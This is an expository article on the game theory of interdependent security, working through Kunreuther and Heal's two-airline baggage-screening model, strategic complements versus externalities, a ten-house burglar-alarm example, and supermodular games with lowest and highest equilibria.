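# Coordination problems and critical mass when security investments are strategic complements

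## Protection that depends on what others do

Households, firms and governments spend money to protect themselves against fires, burglars, computer viruses and bombs. The benefit often depends on whether others do the same. A sprinkler in one flat is worth less when a fire can spread from the flat next door, and a well-maintained computer can still catch a virus from a neglected machine on the same network. Economists call such choices *strategic complements* because when one person adopts a measure, others gain more from adopting it. If one person's adoption reduces what others gain, the choices are *strategic substitutes*. Flu vaccination is the usual example, since somebody surrounded by vaccinated people runs little risk of catching flu.

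When security investments are strategic complements, a population can remain unprotected even though everyone would be better off if everyone bought protection. This can happen when protection is worthwhile only for people whose neighbours have protected themselves. Adoption may then keep growing only once it passes a *critical mass*, the level above which the next person also gains by adopting and below which adoption shrinks back. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, provides the tools for analysing this problem.

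*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses a small model of airlines and their baggage to show that the coordination trap appears even with two decision-makers.

### Two airlines

An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in. It also carries the bags of passengers connecting from other airlines, which Kunreuther and Heal assume it has no time to examine. Each airline therefore faces two risks. The *direct risk* is the chance that a bomb in a bag the airline accepted from its own passengers destroys one of its planes. The *transferred risk* is the chance that a bomb arrives in a bag from an airline that does not screen. Screening eliminates an airline's direct risk but does not reduce its transferred risk.

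The real case behind the model is Pan Am flight 103, which blew up over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988, killing 270 people. According to Heal and Kunreuther's *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, terrorists checked the bomb onto a flight from Malta, the bag was transferred to Pan Am at Frankfurt, and nobody inspected it there or in London because staff assumed that someone had done so at the start. The Scottish judges who tried the case inferred the same route from Frankfurt's baggage records. But according to the High Court of Justiciary's opinion, *Her Majesty’s Advocate v Abdelbaset Ali Mohmed Al Megrahi*, Pan Am did X-ray bags from other airlines at Frankfurt. It did not match them to passengers, and its New York office had told staff to let a plane leave with an X-rayed bag aboard even if the owner had not turned up. Transferred bags therefore got a weak check, whereas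 the model assumes they get none.

In a numerical example, two identical airlines each decide whether to screen bags, and losing a plane costs 1,000. On any trip, an airline that does not screen has a 0.2 chance of losing the plane to one of its own bags. An airline whose partner does not screen has a 0.4 chance that a bomb arrives from the partner. Screening costs 150 per trip. These probabilities are far too high for aviation, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Each airline wants the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of screening plus the loss multiplied by its probability. The two airlines choose at the same time, without talking to each other.

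In the vocabulary of game theory the airlines are the *players*, and what a player ends up with under each combination of choices is its *payoff*. Here the payoffs are costs, so lower is better. For either airline they are:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **This airline screens** | 150 | 550 |
| **This airline does not screen** | 200 | 520 |

Three of the four entries are simple. If both airlines screen, each pays 150 and faces no risk. If only one screens, it pays 150 and still faces the transferred risk, which costs 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 on average, for a total of 550. Its partner faces only its direct risk, which costs 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 on average.

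When neither airline screens, each faces a total of 520, made up of a direct risk of 200 and a transferred risk of 320. The transferred risk is 0.8 × 400 rather than the full 400 because a transferred bomb can do further harm only on the 80% of trips on which the airline's own bags have not already destroyed the plane.

A player's *best reply* is the choice with the best payoff for it, given what the other players choose. Here, each airline's best reply is to do what the other does. If the other airline screens, screening costs 150 and not screening costs 200. If the other airline does not screen, screening costs 550 and not screening costs 520.

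A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria, one where both airlines screen and one where neither does. One airline screening by itself is not an equilibrium, because it could save 30 by stopping and the other airline could save 50 by starting.

Each airline's cost is 150 if both screen and 520 if neither does, so both prefer the equilibrium with screening. But when neither is screening, an airline that starts screening alone raises its cost from 520 to 550. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium will occur, and Kunreuther and Heal call the solution indeterminate.

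The table also shows an *externality*, an effect of one player's choice on another player's payoff. An airline that screens saves its partner 400 if the partner also screens, and 320 if the partner does not. This is a *positive externality* because the partner benefits, and an airline that considers only its own costs ignores it.

### When the cost of screening changes

Everything so far depends on the price of 150. To see what happens at other prices, compare the price with what screening saves the airline that buys it. Beside a partner that screens, screening cuts an airline's expected losses from 200 to zero, a saving of 200. Beside a partner that does not, it cuts them from 520 to 400, a saving of 120. Writing *p* for the direct risk, *q* for the transferred risk and *L* for the loss, Kunreuther and Heal's conditions give these ranges:

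| Cost of screening | General form of the upper limit | What the airlines do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 120 | *p*(1 − *q*)*L* | Both screen, whatever the other does |
| 120 to 200 | *pL* | Each copies the other: two equilibria |
| 200 to 520 | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* | Neither screens, though both would gain if both did |
| Above 520 | none | Neither screens, and universal screening would cost more than it saves |

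At a cost below 120, screening is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best whatever the other player does. No policy is necessary.

Between 120 and 200, the airlines face a *coordination problem*. There are several equilibria, and all the airlines prefer the same one, but it is difficult for them to reach it together. An airline holds back only because it expects its partner to hold back. If it were certain that its partner would screen, it would screen too, out of self-interest.

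When screening costs between 200 and 520, the game looks similar, since nobody screens and everybody would be better off if all did. But the reason is different. Suppose screening costs 300. Each airline would pay 300 if both screened and 520 if neither did. But an airline whose partner screens would pay only 200 by not screening, and an airline whose partner does not screen would pay 700 by screening. Not screening is now the dominant strategy. This is a *social dilemma*. *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) follows the psychologist Robyn Dawes in defining the term by two conditions: each individual does better by making the selfish choice whatever the others do, and all do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does. The two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma.

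In a coordination problem, a believable assurance is enough, because an airline that expects its partner to screen has no reason to break its own promise to do so. In a social dilemma, the same assurance does not help and may even make things worse, because each airline can save 100 by leaving screening to the other. Getting both to screen then requires either a fine or enforceable rule that changes the payoffs, or dealings frequent enough that how the airlines behave today affects how they treat each other later.

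Repeated play encourages investment in protection less when losses are random. Kunreuther and colleagues had pairs of people, mostly students, play the social-dilemma version ten rounds at a time, and compared it with a prisoner's dilemma with certain payoffs. People invested in protection far more often when the payoffs were certain. With random losses, players reacted to their luck as well as to their partners' choices. A player who had not invested when the partner had, and who then suffered no loss, was less likely to invest in the next round.

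The ranges also shift when the airlines have different costs. If one airline pays more than 200 to screen and the other less than 120, the only equilibrium has the cheap one screening and the expensive one not. Kunreuther and Heal point out that such a split requires the two costs to differ by at least *pqL*, which is 80 here, so identical airlines always make the same choice. A smaller difference can remove the trap. An airline that can screen for 100 will do so regardless of its partner's choice, and a partner with a cost of 150 will then do better by screening too.

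### A plane can go down only once

A partner's behaviour affects what an airline gains from screening its own bags, even though in both columns of the table screening stops every bomb that the airline's own passengers check in.

Screening is worth less to the airline when its partner does not screen, because a bomb from the partner can destroy a plane that the airline's screening would have saved. Without screening, bombs in the airline's own bags would destroy the plane on 20 of every 100 trips. If the partner screens, stopping those bombs saves 20 planes, a benefit of 200 per trip. If the partner does not screen, a bomb also arrives from the partner on 40% of those 20 trips, and these 8 planes are lost whether or not the airline screens. Screening then saves only 12 planes, a benefit of 120 per trip.

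Heal and Kunreuther (2003) titled their paper *You Only Die Once* because some harms can happen only once. They note that death, extinction and bankruptcy, like plane crashes, either happen or do not, and a second cause does no further damage.

The airlines' decisions would no longer be interdependent if losses added up, so that two bombs cost 2,000. Two unscreened airlines would then each expect to lose 200 + 400 = 600, and an airline that screened alone would face an expected cost of 150 + 400 = 550. Screening would reduce an airline's expected loss by 200 whether or not its partner screened, so at a cost of 150 both airlines would screen. An unscreened partner would still impose an expected loss of 400 on the other airline, but this externality would not affect whether screening was worthwhile.

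Treating losses as all-or-nothing is well justified for a single flight, since two bombs on one plane are no worse than one. But an airline could lose two planes over a year. Kunreuther and Heal answer that the probabilities are so low that one can reasonably consider only a single loss.

That answer is awkward for their own result, because it implies that few airlines would have screening costs in the range with two equilibria. The width of this coordination range is *pqL*, the loss multiplied by the chance that both bombs would have struck, which is tiny when both risks are small. If the direct and transferred risks were each one in a thousand, a plane worth 1,000 would give a direct loss of 1 per trip. The coordination range would then run from 0.999 to 1, and the social dilemma from 1 to almost 2. Even at the inflated probabilities used above, the dilemma covers a range of 320 and the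 coordination problem a range of 80.

The coordination range can be wider if the loss counted is the whole company rather than one plane. In the first version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal remark that the Lockerbie bombing was enough to end Pan American Airways. A company can fail only once, so the relevant probabilities build up over years of flights. The range can also be wider where the transferred risk is much higher, as on a computer network. A bomb destroys one plane, but a virus that gets into one computer can infect every other machine on the network. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that when nobody else on such a network has protection, the chance of infection from the others approaches certainty as the network grows, and an owner's gain from protecting one machine falls towards zero. The lower limit of the coordination range drops to zero with it, so any cost up to *pL* leaves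 two equilibria. The airline game is therefore probably the clearest demonstration of how the trap works, but a large trap is more likely on a computer network.

### Where the ideas came from

This theory is older than its use in security. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling described *tipping*, his term for a change by a few people that sets off a change by everyone. His best-known example was a white neighbourhood whose remaining white residents all left once the non-white share passed a critical level. Later that decade the operations researcher Donald Topkis developed the mathematics of supermodular games, in which a higher choice by one player makes a higher choice more attractive to the others. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the terms strategic substitutes and strategic complements in 1985, in an article about firms competing in several markets.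 Security researchers took up these ideas after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *Social Reinforcement*, give as the origin of their work on airlines. In *You Only Die Once*, they acknowledged a resemblance to strategic complements but thought that yes-or-no choices and once-only losses made the technical details different. Three years later, Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, applied the theory of supermodular games directly to homeland security and computer security.

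## Strategic complements compared with positive externalities

In Kunreuther and Heal's game, an airline that screens lowers its partner's expected losses and makes screening more worthwhile for the partner. If losses were additive, screening would still lower the partner's expected losses but would not change the partner's incentive to screen.

The *total effect* of a person's adoption is its effect on other people's welfare, and the *marginal effect* is its effect on their gain from adopting. Both terms come from the economics of network effects, which deals with goods such as telephones that become more useful as more people have them. Lelarge (2012) applied them to computer security in *Coordination in Network Security Games*. A positive externality is a positive total effect, while choices are strategic complements when the marginal effect is positive.

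People confuse strategic complements with positive externalities because the two coincide for many goods. Someone without a telephone gets nothing from the telephone network, so each new subscriber raises the gain from buying a telephone by as much as it raises the value of having one. Protection is different because people who do not buy it also benefit when others do. Suppose a neighbour fits sprinklers, and this saves a household 10 a year if it has sprinklers of its own and 30 a year if it does not. The household is better off either way, but its gain from buying sprinklers falls by 20.

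### Increasing externalities

The economist Ilya Segal gave the marginal effect an exact definition. Write *u_i*(1, others) for the payoff of agent *i* when it adopts, given what the others do, and *u_i*(0, others) for its payoff when it does not. Its gain from adopting is

*u_i*(1, others) − *u_i*(0, others).

Externalities are *increasing* if this gain never falls as more of the others adopt, and *decreasing* if it never rises. Halac (2024) states the condition in this yes-or-no form in *Contracting for Coordination*.

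*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) states the same inequality for choices of any size, in terms of how others' actions affect an agent. The condition holds if those actions do the agent more good, or less harm, the more the agent itself does. In the airline example, an airline gains 50 by screening if its partner screens and loses 30 by screening if its partner does not, a difference of 80. The partner's screening is worth 400 to an airline that screens and 320 to one that does not, also a difference of 80. The two versions agree because both calculations use the same four payoffs and subtract them in a different order.

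Segal was writing about contracts. One party, the *principal*, makes offers to several *agents*, and each agent's payoff depends on what the others agree to as well as on its own deal. Whether the others' agreement helps or harms an agent is a separate matter from whether it makes the agent keener to agree, and Segal's examples include every combination:

| | Others' acceptance makes accepting more attractive | Others' acceptance makes accepting less attractive |
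|---|---|---|
| **Others' acceptance helps** | Buying a video recorder compatible with other people's | Selling shares to a raider who will run the company better |
| **Others' acceptance harms** | Signing a contract to buy only from a monopolist | Buying supplies that competing firms also buy |

The shareholders are like people on a network where everyone else is careful. The more shares the raider holds, the more the company is worth, so each shareholder hopes the others will sell but would rather keep their own.

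The monopolist's contract works the other way. Suppose there are three buyers, each of whom would save 100 if a rival firm entered the market, and the rival will enter only if at least two buyers are free to deal with it. The monopolist offers each buyer 1 to sign. A buyer who expects the others to refuse would give up the 100 by signing. A buyer who expects both others to sign gains 1 by signing too, because the rival will stay out either way. Both all three refusing and all three signing are equilibria, although each buyer gets 100 in the first and only 1 in the second.

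The 1999 article uses increasing externalities mainly to compare public offers with private ones, and it refers readers to other work on multiple equilibria. The argument is in an appendix to the working-paper version, Segal (1997), *Contracting with Externalities*, where the principal makes public offers and the agents accept or refuse at the same time. If the principal pays no more than necessary, each agent is just willing to accept when all the others accept.

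What happens next depends on the marginal effect. If externalities are decreasing, an agent who expects some of the others to refuse is at least as keen to accept. Accepting is then never the worse choice, and a slightly better offer makes universal acceptance the only equilibrium. If externalities are increasing, an agent who expects the others to refuse has nothing to gain by accepting, so universal refusal is an equilibrium too. Segal then asks which of the two the agents prefer. They prefer universal acceptance when externalities are positive and universal refusal when they are negative. (In Segal (2003), *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, the principal can no longer count on getting the preferred equilibrium, which changes what the offers must look like.)

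### Benefits for the protected and the unprotected

Lelarge's model has a large population in which each person either buys protection or does not. The fraction who have bought it is γ. An unprotected person suffers a loss with probability *p*(0, γ) and a protected person with probability *p*(1, γ). Lelarge measures the benefit of other people's protection from the starting point *p*(0, 0), where nobody has any, and splits it in two:

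- *g*(γ) = *p*(0, 0) − *p*(0, γ) is the fall in risk for someone without protection.
- *g*(γ) + *h*(γ) = *p*(0, 0) − *p*(1, γ) is the fall in risk for someone with it.

When a fraction γ of people have protection, a person without it avoids a loss with probability *g*(γ), and a person with it does so with probability *g*(γ) + *h*(γ). Someone who stands to lose ℓ buys protection at cost *c* if ℓ*h*(γ) is greater than *c*. Externalities are positive if *g* and *g* + *h* both rise with γ, but investments are strategic complements only if *h* rises. Externalities can therefore be positive while *h* falls, as long as *h* falls more slowly than *g* rises.

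The airline game gives an example of both possibilities. Ordinary screening stops only the bombs in an airline's own passengers' bags. A hypothetical better scanner also stops three-quarters of the bombs arriving from a partner that does not screen. With the probabilities used earlier, an airline without protection loses its plane on 52% of trips if its partner does not screen and on 20% if its partner does. The table shows the reduction from 52%, in percentage points.

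| | Partner unprotected | Partner protected |
|---|---|---|
| *g*, airline without protection | 0 | 32 |
| *g* + *h*, airline with ordinary screening | 12 | 52 |
| *h*, gain from ordinary screening | 12 | 20 |
| *g* + *h*, airline with the better scanner | 42 | 52 |
| *h*, gain from the better scanner | 42 | 20 |

A partner's protection makes an airline safer in every case. It raises the gain from ordinary screening but lowers the better scanner's gain from 420 to 200 per trip. Whether *h* rises depends partly on how much of the risk from others a measure removes.

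Suppose the better scanner costs 250. An airline will buy it if its partner has none and will do without if its partner has one. There are still two equilibria, but in each only one airline buys. The buyer pays 250 and carries a remaining risk of 100, for a total of 350, while the other airline's total is 200. If both bought, each would pay 250, and their joint total would fall from 550 to 500. But this is not an equilibrium, because either airline could save 50 by dropping its scanner. Assuring an airline that its partner will buy therefore gives it a reason not to buy, whereas the same assurance solves the coordination problem with ordinary screening.

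People therefore buy too little protection in both cases, but for different reasons. Lelarge proves that if externalities are positive, a planner who cared about everyone's costs would have more of the population invest than do in equilibrium, whether or not *h* rises.

Lelarge also contrasts security with fax machines, the standard example of a good that needs a critical mass. A new fax machine helps people who own one and harms people who don't by leaving them further behind, so the gap between the two groups must widen. A newly protected computer helps both protected and unprotected users, so the gap may widen or narrow.

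### Ten houses and one burglar

So far other people's protection has been good news. Burglar alarms can be strategic complements when it is bad news.

Imagine a street of ten houses and a burglar who will rob exactly one of them. Alarms are visible from the road. The burglar picks at random among the houses without an alarm, and if every house has one, picks at random among all ten. A burglary costs a household 1,000 and an alarm costs 300. The gain from an alarm depends on how many of the other nine households have one:

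| Other houses with alarms | Expected loss without an alarm | Expected loss with an alarm | Gain from an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 6 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 7 | 333 | 0 | 333 |
| 8 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Nobody buying an alarm is an equilibrium, because each household's one-in-ten chance of a burglary has an expected cost of 100, and avoiding it would cost 300. Everybody buying is also an equilibrium. Each household then pays 300 and still has a one-in-ten chance of a burglary, for an expected total of 400, but a household that gave up its alarm would be the only target on the street and would lose 1,000 for certain.

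Once seven other houses have alarms, the gain from buying one exceeds the price, so an eighth household will buy, and then the ninth and tenth. The alarms satisfy Segal's condition at every step, and the street has a threshold, like a computer network where everyone wants to be safe. But crossing the threshold leaves every household worse off. Each household's cost rises from 100 to 400, because the street has spent 3,000 on alarms and still suffers one burglary.

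In Lelarge's notation, this is the reverse of the better scanner case. Each new alarm raises the risk for houses without one, so *g* falls. The tenth alarm also raises the risk for the other nine houses from zero to one in ten, so *g* + *h* falls as well. But *h*, the gain from buying, rises from 10 percentage points to 90.

Cheaper alarms would leave the residents worse off than if nobody bought one. At a price of 90, an alarm is worth buying whatever the neighbours do, so every household buys one and pays 190 in all. This is a social dilemma like the one the airlines face when screening is expensive, except that the dominant strategy is to buy and the residents end up with too much protection.

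The burglar in the example comes from Shavell (1991), *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*. Iron bars on a window may send a thief to another house, which Shavell calls the *diversion effect*. The effect disappears when every house has bars, because no house without them is left. Collett-Schmitt, in *Alarming Behavior*, makes the same assumption about alarms that a household advertises with a sign or sticker. Hui-Wen and Png (1994), in *Private Security*, model visible precautions and find that potential victims' spending on security is a strategic complement. They also find that this spending is more likely to divert crime than to deter it when the property is valuable or other victims are easy to find.

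Hiding the precaution reverses both effects. Thieves cannot see a safe from the street, so a household that installs one does not push them next door. But if safes become common, burglary pays less everywhere and thieves do less of it. In Shavell's model, this *deterrence effect* helps every household, including those without safes, and makes a safe less worth having. If a safe would keep 800 out of a burglar's hands, it is worth 80 a year to a household with a 10% chance of a break-in, but only 40 once the neighbours' safes have cut the chance to 5%. Hidden safes therefore have positive externalities and are strategic substitutes. Lojack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars, is a real example. According to *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, it does not lower the chance that a thief takes the car that carries it, so any fall in car theft that it causes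 benefits car owners in general.

### Which equilibrium is better

A short argument connects the total effect to the ranking of the equilibria. Suppose that nobody adopting and everybody adopting are both equilibria.

If adoption helps people who have not adopted, an equilibrium in which everybody adopts is better for everyone than one in which nobody does. When its partner screens, the cost to an airline that does not screen falls from 520 to 200. Because both screening is an equilibrium, the airline can lower its cost further, to 150, by screening too.

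If adoption harms people who have adopted, nobody adopting is better than everyone adopting. A household with an alarm pays 400 when all its neighbours have alarms and 300 when none do. Nobody buying is an equilibrium, so a household on a street without alarms does better still by not having one, and pays 100.

Complementarity can make both high and low adoption equilibria, but it does not determine which is better. That depends on whether each person's adoption helps or harms the others. Subsidising alarms on the ten-house street because few people had them and each purchase encouraged the next would push the residents towards the worse equilibrium.

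Real alarms are harder to classify because they can both divert burglars and deter them. Shavell shows that households acting alone may buy too much or too little visible protection, compared with what they would choose together. They buy too much if diversion is the stronger effect. They buy too little if one household's precautions send few thieves elsewhere but precautions on every house would make theft much less rewarding. The example of the street of ten houses leaves out deterrence because its burglar always robs somebody. Field data are needed to show how far real burglars behave that way.

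## Supermodularity and the lowest and highest equilibrium

Two airlines that each decide yes or no have only four combinations of choices to check. Ten agents have 1,024, and the users of a large network have far too many to list. Topkis's theory of *supermodular games* removes the need to list them. Such a game always has an equilibrium with the least protection and one with the most, although the two may be the same, and a simple procedure finds both. The proofs use only a little lattice theory, the algebra of ordered sets.

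### Ten agents on a network

Suppose ten people have computers on the same network and play the airline game in the many-player form that Heal and Kunreuther use. An unprotected machine has a 0.1 chance of causing its owner a loss directly, and a separate 0.1 chance of passing a loss on to each of the other nine owners. Protection costs 70. It stops every loss that would start on the owner's machine, including those it would pass on, but not losses that arrive from other machines. Each owner can suffer a loss only once, and it costs 1,000.

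As with the planes, protection helps an agent only if nothing arrives from the others. With *u* unprotected others, the chance that nothing arrives is 0.9^*u*, so the gain from protection is 100 × 0.9^*u*:

| Other agents with protection | Gain from protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38.7 |
| 1 | 43.0 |
| 2 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 53.1 |
| 4 | 59.0 |
| 5 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 72.9 |
| 7 | 81.0 |
| 8 | 90.0 |
| 9 | 100.0 |

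At a cost of 70, an agent buys protection if at least six of the others have it. If all ten buy, each pays 70 and faces no risk. If nobody does, each has only about a 0.35 chance (0.9^10) of escaping all ten hazards, and the expected loss is 651. An agent who bought protection alone would do worse, paying 70 and expecting to lose 613 to hazards from the other nine, for a total of 683.

### Putting combinations in order

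A *profile* lists what every agent does. One profile is higher than another if nobody does less in it and somebody does more. Some pairs of profiles can't be ranked this way. For example, if only Ann has protection in one profile and only Bob has it in another, neither profile is higher.

Two such profiles still have a *join*, the lowest profile that is at least as high as both, and a *meet*, the highest profile that is no higher than either. Everyone protected in either profile is protected in the join, and only those protected in both are protected in the meet. For Ann's profile and Bob's, both of them are protected in the join and nobody is protected in the meet. A *lattice* is an ordered set that contains the join and meet of every pair of its members. A *complete* lattice contains the join and meet of any collection of its members, and every finite lattice is complete.

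The 1,024 profiles form a lattice, but some ordinary sets of choices do not. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) gives the example of pairs of numbers that add up to no more than 1. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to the set, but their join, (1, 1), does not. A manager who divides one fixed budget between two security measures has a set of options like this. *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games* (Yildiz, 2010) points out that budgets are an important gap in the theory. Later work fills some of this gap.

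A payoff is *supermodular* if, for any two profiles, its values at their join and meet add up to at least the sum of its values at the two profiles. The payoffs of the two airlines in the first example satisfy this. The first airline's cost is 550 when only it screens and 200 when only the second airline does, for a total of 750. Its cost is 150 at the join, where both screen, and 520 at the meet, where neither does, for a total of 670. Lower costs are higher payoffs, so the inequality holds by a margin of 80.

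The partner's screening raises the first airline's gain from screening by the same 80. *Increasing differences* means that the gain from a higher action never falls as others choose higher actions. For a yes-or-no choice, this is the same as Segal's increasing externalities. Rearranging the inequality for increasing differences gives the supermodularity condition.

For larger sets of choices, Yildiz proves that a payoff is supermodular exactly when it has increasing differences between players and is supermodular in each player's own choices. The second requirement holds automatically if each player's options lie on a single scale, such as no or yes, or an amount of money. The join of any two options is then the higher one and the meet is the lower, so both sides of the inequality are the same sum. The ten-agent game therefore needs only increasing differences.

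Whether an agent's own measures complement each other matters when it chooses several at once. Suppose two measures cost 80 and 90, and either is worth 100 alone, but together they are worth only 120 because they do much the same job. The agent buys the cheaper one. If a neighbour's adoption then adds 10 to the value of the first measure and 40 to the value of the second, the agent's best choice is to buy only the second. The neighbour's adoption makes the first measure more valuable, yet the agent stops buying it because the two measures are substitutes.

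### Best replies that never fall

Topkis proved that in a supermodular game an agent's best reply never falls when others raise their actions. This is easy to see for a yes-or-no choice. If protection is worth its cost when six others have it, and the gain from it never shrinks as more people get it, then it is also worth its cost when seven others have it.

With several levels of spending, suppose an agent prefers level 3 to level 1, and then the others spend more. By increasing differences, the advantage of 3 over 1 is at least as large as before, so the agent still prefers 3 to 1. If two levels tie for best, the theorem applies to both the highest and the lowest best reply. The proof doesn't require smooth payoffs or steadily diminishing returns, which is useful for security, where people mostly buy a product or don't.

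Without increasing differences, the outcome the theorem rules out can occur even with one agent and no network. Lelarge discusses an example from the information-security economists Gordon and Loeb, in which spending *x* cuts the chance of a breach from *v* to *v* raised to the power *x* + 1. If a breach would cost 10, an owner should spend 1.8 when the initial chance of a breach is 50%, and 2.6 when it is 80%. At 90% the owner should spend nothing, because each unit of spending reduces the expected loss by less than one unit. So people at greater risk don't always have more reason to protect themselves, and Lelarge's own theorem gives conditions under which they do.

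### From rising best replies to equilibria

Let *F* be the rule that takes a profile and returns everyone's best replies to it, choosing the higher reply when there is a tie. A *fixed point* of *F*, a profile it leaves unchanged, is an equilibrium because everyone is making a best reply. By Topkis's result, *F* is increasing, so raising the profile never lowers anyone's reply.

Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved that every rising rule on a complete lattice has a lowest and a highest fixed point. The proof takes a few lines:

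1. Collect every profile that *F* either raises or leaves alone. In the ten-agent game these are the profiles in which no protected agent wants to stop, which means nobody has protection or at least seven agents do. There are 177 of them.
2. Take the join of the whole collection and call it *J*. Here *J* is the profile in which all ten have protection.
3. Every profile in the collection is no higher than *J*, so *F* sends it no higher than *F*(*J*). Each was also no higher than its own image, so *F*(*J*) is at least as high as all of them. *J* is the lowest profile with that property, so *F*(*J*) is at least as high as *J*.
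4. Apply *F* once more. Since *F* is rising, it does not lower *F*(*J*) either, so *F*(*J*) belongs to the collection, and *J* is at least as high as *F*(*J*).
5. Each is at least as high as the other, so they are equal, and *J* is an equilibrium. Every other equilibrium is in the collection, so *J* is the highest.

The same argument with the order reversed, taking the lowest best reply at each tie, gives the lowest equilibrium. In *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, Vives (1990) used these methods to show that these games always have an equilibrium, and that there is always a lowest and a highest one.

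The search is even shorter when the agents are identical. If they swap names, an equilibrium remains an equilibrium, and the highest and lowest equilibria don't change. All agents must therefore make the same choice in each of those two. In the ten-agent game, that leaves only two of the 1,024 profiles to check. It is an equilibrium for no agent to have protection if the cost is at least 38.7, and for every agent to have it if the cost is at most 100.

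When agents differ, repeated best replies lead to the highest equilibrium if everybody starts out protected. No action can rise in the first round, because all are already at their maximum, and none can rise later, because with strategic complements an agent's best reply never increases when others protect less. There are finitely many action profiles, so the process must stop. Starting with nobody protected leads to the lowest equilibrium in the same way.

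With ten identical agents and a cost of 70, both runs stop immediately, because protection is worth 100 to each agent when all the others are protected and only 38.7 when none are. Now suppose protection costs three of the agents only 35. In the run that starts with no one protected, those three buy in the first round. Protection is then worth 53.1 to each of the other seven, which is less than their cost of 70, so the run stops. The lowest equilibrium now has three protected agents, and the highest still has all ten.

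### What careful players can do, and where learning leads

Nash equilibrium assumes that everyone correctly expects what everyone else will do. Milgrom and Roberts showed that behaviour stays between the lowest and highest equilibria even under much weaker assumptions.

The argument starts from *dominated* choices, which do worse than some other choice whatever the other players do. A sensible player never makes a dominated choice. Once everybody knows that, the players can ignore each other's dominated choices, which may make further choices dominated, and so on. The airlines with screening costs of 100 and 150 reached their equilibrium this way.

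In a supermodular game, the choices that survive repeated elimination of dominated choices all lie between the lowest and highest equilibrium. Suppose all the other agents make their highest remaining choices. An agent that goes above its highest best reply then gets a lower payoff than that reply would give. By increasing differences, the loss is at least as large when the others choose less, so the higher choice is dominated. The same holds for every agent, which lowers the upper bound on everyone's choices. Repeating the argument brings this bound down exactly as best replies do from the top, until it reaches the highest equilibrium. The same argument from below raises the lower bound to the lowest equilibrium.

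In the version of the game with three low-cost agents, those three will buy protection if they avoid dominated choices. Each of the other seven has good reason to do whatever it expects the rest to do. When the game has only one equilibrium, repeatedly eliminating dominated choices leaves each player with one choice, so players can work out the result without any experience of the game.

Players who learn from experience instead of reasoning end up within the same limits. Milgrom and Roberts require only that each player eventually makes choices that the others' fairly recent behaviour could justify. This covers players who choose the best reply to what others did last month, to others' long-run average behaviour, or to beliefs they update by the rules of probability. In a game with finitely many choices, play stays between the lowest and highest equilibrium from some date onwards.

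These limits narrow down the possible outcomes more when the two equilibria are closer together. Milgrom and Roberts note that the limits can be too wide to help, and that the lowest and highest possible profiles may both be equilibria. This happens in the ten-agent game at a cost of 70, where nobody investing and everybody investing are both equilibria, so the limits rule out no profile.

The outcome of learning then depends on the starting point. Suppose six agents have protection and four don't. Each of the six has five protected others, so it gains 65.6 from protection and drops it. Each of the four has six protected others, so it would gain 72.9 and buys protection. If they all act at once, four agents are protected after the first round and none after the second. If they act one at a time and an unprotected agent goes first, its purchase brings the number to seven and the remaining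 three also buy, but if a protected agent goes first, its exit brings the number to five and the others also stop.

*On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games* notes that a single equilibrium attracts play from every starting point, but no equilibrium can do so when there are several. An equilibrium can still be *locally* stable, meaning that play returns to it after a small disturbance. The lowest and highest equilibria of the ten-agent game are both locally stable. For example, if all ten agents are protected and two forget to renew, each of the two still has eight protected others, so each would gain 90 by buying protection and does so again.

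### When protection becomes cheaper

*Monotone comparative statics* studies when a change in conditions moves results in only one direction. A price cut adds the same amount to each agent's gain from protection, so an agent's best reply to any given profile stays the same or rises. The lowest and highest equilibria therefore also stay the same or rise (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024, *Strategic complementarity in games*, a survey of the field).

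A lower price cannot reduce the highest equilibrium. If nobody wanted to stop investing at the old highest equilibrium, nobody wants to stop there at a lower price. That profile therefore belongs to Tarski's collection at the new price, so the join of the collection, which is the new highest equilibrium, is at least as high. The same argument in reverse works for the lowest equilibrium.

A price cut can leave both the lowest and the highest equilibrium unchanged. With ten identical agents, cutting the price from 70 to 40 changes neither. A further cut to 38 moves the lowest equilibrium from nobody protected to everybody protected, because the price is then below the 38.7 that protection is worth to an agent acting alone. A cut from 110 to 95 moves the highest equilibrium from nobody to everybody but leaves the lowest at nobody. Universal protection is then possible, but agents who start unprotected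 still have no reason to change.

Vives and Vravosinos also show that if agents are at an equilibrium when the price of protection falls, and then adjust by best replies, they reach an equilibrium with at least as much protection as before. This result relies on increasing differences. If protection were a strategic substitute, some agents might drop it when others bought it.

### An equilibrium in the middle

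The ten-agent game at a cost of 70 also has a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each agent chooses at random and buys protection with a probability of about 61%. The expected gain from buying is then exactly 70, so each agent is indifferent. Each agent's expected cost is 370, compared with 70 if everyone buys and 651 if no one does. This equilibrium does not change the ranking of the others. Echenique (2003), in *Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities*, showed that when each player's options lie on one scale, the lowest and highest equilibria involve no randomness even if players may randomise.

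In the mixed equilibrium, agents buy less protection when it is cheaper. At a cost of 60, they are indifferent only if each buys with a probability of about 45%. Yildiz warns of a similar effect in a model where people search for trading partners. When a match becomes more valuable, search increases in the highest equilibrium, stays at zero in the lowest, and falls in the one between.

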